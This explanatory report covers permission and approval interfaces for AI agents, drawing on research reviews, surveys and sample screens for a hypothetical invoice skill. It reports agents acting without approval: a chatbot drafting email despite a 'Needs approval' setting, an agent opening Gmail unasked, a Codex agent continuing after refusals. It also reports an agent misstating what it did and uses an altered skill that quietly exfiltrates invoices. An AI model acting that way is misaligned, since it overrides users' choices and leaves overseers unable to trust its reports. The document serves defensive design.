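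### What products and research prototypes offer

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and looked for three qualities. Twelve systems required little effort from the user, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language. Eleven specified their rules formally, giving them an exact meaning that software can check. Twelve enforced the rules deterministically, either with code that always gives the same answer or by following the user's decisions.

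None of the 21 systems combined low user effort, deterministic enforcement and formal specifications. Of the 12 low-effort systems, five also had deterministic enforcement and two others had formal specifications. AC4A and Prudentia were among the closest, but AC4A, which turns ordinary-language requests into access rules, didn't define those rules formally, and Prudentia asked the user too often. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and none included a proof that its enforcement worked correctly.

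Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial products in May and June 2026. Most either asked the user often or left decisions to a model that the user could barely inspect or control.

| Product | What they found |
|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | With email drafts set to "Needs approval", it sometimes created one without asking |
| Claude Cowork (desktop agent) | The user couldn't withdraw a session's access to a folder within the app |
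| ChatGPT (chat mode) | It asked before every action that a permission covered, and users couldn't approve in advance |
| ChatGPT (agent mode) | It had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Auto-review was off by default, and turning it on applied it to every tool in the session |

The Claude chatbot's behaviour is the most serious of these because the setting gave users false information. When the researchers asked why it had created the draft, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users couldn't turn off this automatic approval without giving up the tool. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Claude Code's auto mode is a separate feature, which users can turn off.

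In Cowork, a new session started without the old session's permissions, and the app's warning suggested that those permissions had ended. But the old session stayed in the history and regained its folder access when the researchers reopened it. As far as they could tell, a user could permanently remove that access only by using the operating system's own controls, if it had any, or by uninstalling the app.

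## How can an interface show capabilities without overwhelming the user?

An interface has to pick out the facts that could change a user's decision and show them while the user can still act on them. Claude Cowork's users, for example, needed to know whether an old session could still open their folder. A complete list of permissions might have contained the answer, but the Android studies found that few people read such lists.

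### What people look at when they decide

The October 2026 study *Let the Agent Do It?* examined how software practitioners judge permission requests from coding agents, using 18 interviews and then a survey of 115 people. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees, who answered in their own words, described partial understanding or none. Both groups relied on what they could observe. Among survey respondents, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes and 67.0% checked its logs or displayed reasoning, but 62.6% had doubted whether an agent's description of its actions was accurate.

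Since they couldn't see everything, they judged requests by a few features.

| Feature of the request | Share of the 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Scope | 81.3% are more likely to allow access with clear bounds |
| Risk | 98.1% are more likely to allow read-only access, and 69.2% are less likely to allow deletion |
| Fit with the task | 67.3% are less likely to allow a request that doesn't match the task |
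| Environment | 82.2% are more likely to allow access in a controlled or isolated environment |

Some limits were absolute. 61.7% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator access.

The command `python scripts/build_sheet.py March` seems to fit the task because it includes the right folder name, but the user can't learn about the other three features from it.

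The preference for read-only access could also mislead people. The altered `invoice-sheet` only reads the invoices on the user's computer, but it does harm by sending them elsewhere. If an interface listed "reads invoices" and "uses the internet" on separate lines, the user would have to work out that `invoice-sheet` could send the invoices over the internet.

People may not read the information they ask for. In the survey, 57.9% wanted a lasting log of the agent's activity, but 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much text. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and all of them worked in software. Office workers might have different priorities.

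### Which designs have users tried?

Most products rely on controls that apply before or during the work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production and found that 14 let users write policies, 15 used approval prompts and 16 had settings for the agent's scope. The table lists the designs in the order a user would meet them.

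| When | Design | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | A short statement of consequences | Indirect: few people read Android's permission lists |
| Before work | Approval of a plan | In use, with a known rejection rate but no reasons |
| During work | Checks at calculated points | Tested with 48 people for time and preference |
| During work | Prompts that describe effects in plain language | Used in Yan's experiment, but not compared with technical wording |
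| During work | Check-ins learned from past decisions | A prototype tested on invented developers |
| After work | A log, undo and revocation | Practitioners ask for logs and finer control |
| Update | A notice of new access only | None: a proposal |

### At installation: consequences first, code one step away

An installation screen for `invoice-sheet` could look like this.

```
Install invoice-sheet?
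Makes a spreadsheet from a folder of invoices.

It can:
  - read the folder you choose each time
  - create invoices.xlsx in that folder
  - get exchange rates from rates.example

It could send details from your invoices to rates.example.
This computer blocks other folders and websites.

[Install]   [Cancel]   [See files and code]
```

The screen has about 50 words, which take about 13 seconds to read at the speed assumed earlier. It explains the consequences of the skill's declared permissions, and the sentence about invoice details connects what the skill reads with what it sends. A user who wants to check the script can open it from the same screen.

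The sentence about blocking is true only if the host enforces the block. Under Claude Code's default sandbox, the screen would have to show that the script can read almost the whole computer.

Short descriptions can also leave out consequences, such as what "Create invoices.xlsx" will do to last month's file of the same name. Adding each such detail would make the screen longer, and few people may read even the short version. The screen may be useful mainly because it states limits that the host can then enforce without asking again.

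### Before work: approving a plan

Some agents can propose a plan and wait for approval before they start. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and interprets this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more.

The figure could reflect developers' preferences as much as careful review. A developer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or takes too many steps, and Anthropic gives no breakdown of reasons. In the earlier survey of 203 developers, risk was a less common reason to step in than a poor approach. The two rates also have different baselines, because a plan contains more choices that someone could dislike than a single command does.

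Plan approval may be worthwhile even if most rejections are about taste. A user who rejects a plan loses only the time spent planning, and one approval can replace dozens of later prompts. A list of the changes the agent intends to make is the part of a plan that helps users catch overreach, because they can compare it with their request.

A plan doesn't bind the agent, though, and its text can be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on everyday tasks. Most often, the error was that an agent carried out a different action from the one it listed. One agent reported choosing 4 July as a travel date while the screen showed 9 July. A plan for the altered `invoice-sheet` would probably list "run the invoice script on March" and leave out the second website, because the model would have no information about it. For a user's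 approval to constrain the agent, the host would have to turn the plan into limits on files, websites and commands.

### During work: choosing when to interrupt

Checking every step takes too long, but a user who checks only at the end may find a long series of errors. Zhou and colleagues treat the choice of when to check as a problem of saving time. In their first study, people who found a wrong result usually went back to the start, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

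The team's model weighs the cost of another check against the cost of finding and repairing a late discovery. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the host is considering a check after step *j*. In a simplified version where all steps are alike:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *p*^(*j*−*i*) *V*(*j*) + Σ *p*^(*m*−*i*−1) (1−*p*) [(*m*−*i*)*d* + (*j*−*m*+1)*r* + *V*(*m*−1)]

- *T*(*i*, *j*) is the expected time to finish if the next check comes after step *j*.
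- *p* is the chance that the agent gets a step right.
- *c* is the time for one check, *d* the time to inspect one step while looking for an error, and *r* the time to redo one step.
- *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish from a confirmed step *k*.

The second term covers the case where every step since the last check is correct. The sum, over *m* from *i*+1 to *j*, covers each possible position of the first error. The host chooses the *j* that gives the smallest total. The total excludes the time to explain a correction because the user has to spend it wherever the check is placed.

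In this model, an agent that gets 90% of steps right has only a 35% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, so an early check can save a lot of repeated work.

#### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 participants supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the calculated checks and a single check at the end. The calculated checks reduced the average time per task from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them.

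Checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The setting favoured extra checks because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and checks would catch fewer errors with a more reliable agent.

The study used checking at the end as its baseline, so it doesn't show how much time people would save compared with answering a prompt at every step. It also measured time and mistakes rather than security, and participants who repaired a shopping cart faced no attacker and lost no data.

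The model places the check after a step has run, so it only works if the agent can redo a bad step. The agent can't undo a sent email or restore a deleted file with no copy. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is, but they didn't test this. In a longer job where the agent makes the invoice spreadsheet and then emails it to an accountant, one check before the email could let the user correct both the totals and the recipient.

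#### The one prompt for `invoice-sheet`

If the host reserves prompts for irreversible actions and new connections outside the computer, the user sees a prompt only when the altered script tries to reach a second website, `files.example`.

```
invoice-sheet is trying to contact a new website

Website:       files.example
Could send:    any of the 14 invoices it has read
You asked for: a spreadsheet of March invoices
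Undo:          not possible after sending

[Don't send]   [Allow once]   [See details]
```

The prompt covers what the practitioners said they weigh. It gives the scope of the possible loss and shows the request beside the user's own task. It also states whether the action can be undone, which the practitioner study recommends along with naming any way to recover. The prompt uses "could send" because a host with access only to the website's name can't determine what the script is about to transmit, though it can list the files the script has opened.

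Refusing might also stop the spreadsheet if the script fails without its second connection. A user with a deadline would then have a reason to choose "Allow once". The host could reduce that pressure by keeping the last working version of the script and offering to run it instead.

#### Counting the prompts

Suppose the user processes 14 invoices every month and the altered script first runs in December. The table compares three hosts over the year, assuming the user refuses the second website and the script does not try again.

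| Host | Prompts in an ordinary month | Prompts in the year | Does a prompt name the second website? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before each command | 2 | 24 | No |
| Asks about every command, file and website | 18 | 217 | Yes, in one of the 217 |
| Uses the installation screen and enforces its limits | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The 18 prompts are for two commands, 14 invoices, one website and one new spreadsheet. The third host also shows one installation screen and has the user choose a folder 12 times, although choosing a folder is part of asking for the work.

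The count depends on a complete declaration and an effective sandbox. It doesn't measure whether someone who sees one prompt a year would read that prompt.

#### Learning when to ask

A host could adjust its prompts to each user. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a developer's approvals, refusals and corrections. In an initial survey of 21 experienced users, 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones and two wanted it to ask only about risky or unexpected events.

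Hedwig scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of a change, its security sensitivity and earlier refusals of similar actions. In the team's demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 run silently and appear only in a summary. Actions between 0.20 and 0.90 run with a note for later inspection, and those below 0.20 need approval. Hard limits, such as a ban on changing one folder, apply before scoring.

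The middle group is a useful option between prompting the user and acting silently. But it suits only actions the user can undo, and Hedwig doesn't yet account for reversibility.

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two programming tasks containing 11 changes. They invented a cautious and a permissive developer, and had a language model decide which changes each would want to review. For the cautious developer, Hedwig caught all four of those changes but also asked unnecessarily about two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions, caught two. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The comparison left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, and each setup ran only once. The team describes the result as illustrative and hasn't run a formal user study.

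Learning from approvals also risks mistaking fatigue for trust. Hedwig treats an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that the developer wants fewer check-ins, but many Claude Code users would probably reach that rate, including those who click without reading. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help it tell the two apart, but this would need testing with people who are tired or in a hurry.

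### After work: a log, undo and revocation

Some harm becomes visible only once the agent has finished. A log could keep the whole run of `invoice-sheet` to a few lines.

```
invoice-sheet 1.2, used for "March invoices"
  Read        14 files in March
  Contacted   rates.example
  Created     invoices.xlsx            [Undo]
  Blocked     nothing
```

In the practitioner survey, 45.8% of respondents wanted to see what the agent had accessed, and one interviewee imagined a map of the file system showing where the agent had been. The study recommends highlighting important actions and unexpected behaviour, because a full record can be as tiring to read as a stream of prompts.

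The host can name the skill here because the script came from the skill's folder, but it can't name one for a command the model chose itself. Claude Code's `/usage` command already shows which skills, subagents and MCP servers use up the user's plan limits, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). An access log would need similar labels for files and websites.

The log should also record what happened after a refusal. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent then stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals. A log that showed each refused action beside the agent's next attempt would help users check this.

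Undo reduces the number of decisions that need a prompt. If the host keeps a copy of any file before changing it, the user can reverse a bad change to a spreadsheet with a click. The copies take up space, and the host may have to keep private material that the user meant to delete. Undo works only for changes on the user's own computer.

#### Withdrawing access

Users should be able to reverse permissions as well as changes to files, since they may regret a grant that seemed sensible at the time. Of the six research systems in Michael and Roesner's review that clearly let users change or withdraw permissions, two allow it only between sessions. Two other systems learn from the user's decisions but offer no way to undo what they have learned. Hedwig lets a developer withdraw trust for one topic, such as changes to a program's public interface, and keep the rest of its history.

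Commercial products have similar gaps. Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang surveyed 18 web agents for the CHI 2026 conference on human–computer interaction. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, they found overly coarse permissions and missing or deceptive options for withdrawal. They also found that the system could apply a broader permission than the one a user chose during an interaction. For example, a user might approve one email while the agent's connection to the account still covers the whole mailbox.

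The way apps connect to accounts may contribute to this. IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026), an Internet-Draft rather than an agreed standard, explains that the usual model assumes the user is present and approves a fixed set of permissions at the start. But an agent may discover what it needs only partway through a task.

A permissions page should show all access that is still active, including access held by old sessions and connected accounts. A "Remove access" button has to act on all of these, as Cowork's reopened sessions show. The page could also group permissions by the job that needed them, so a user who has finished preparing the March accounts can remove that job's access in one step.

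### On update: only the new access

When a skill changes, most users won't want to compare the old and new scripts. The host can instead compare the access each version needs, and interrupt the user only if the new version needs more.

```
invoice-sheet 1.3 needs new access

New:  contact files.example
      It could send details from your invoices there.

[Keep 1.2]   [Update]   [See changed text and code]
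```

A corrected spelling mistake would produce only a line in the log.

With fewer notices, users may miss changes in a skill's behavior, because a skill can behave differently without needing new access. An author could also leave the new website out of the declaration, and the user would then first learn of it from the prompt during the run. Keeping the old version is also risky if the update fixes a security flaw.

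### Developers, office workers and administrators

A developer may see hundreds of commands a day and can understand most of them. Approving each one would be tiring, and version control already lets the developer inspect and undo many changes. A sandbox, plan approval and a review of the finished changes should therefore work better for developers than frequent prompts. The interface should keep the exact command and code easy to open, because a plain-language summary can hide a detail that a developer would recognise. Work on live systems still needs separate approval.

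An office worker using `invoice-sheet` has neither advantage. The host has to save copies of files itself, describe effects in ordinary words and treat actions such as choosing a folder as granting permission. "See files and code" doesn't help much if the user can't read Python, so the host has to keep them safe without it by refusing undeclared access by default, while still producing a spreadsheet where possible.

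Administrators make decisions for people whose tasks they may never see. They need a list of installed skills and versions, sorted by what each skill can access, with combinations such as passwords and network access at the top. One administrator could then review a skill's request to access a new website, instead of every employee getting the same prompt.

Claude Code has some of these controls. Administrators can set one permission mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. They can also add actions that the reviewer must refuse even when an employee asks for them. One customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

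A central rule replaces hundreds of separate decisions, but one mistake in it affects everyone. If the administrator forgets to allow `rates.example`, `invoice-sheet` stops working across the company, and employees may look for a way around the block. They need a quick way to request an exception, and the administrator needs to see which job requires it and when the access can end.
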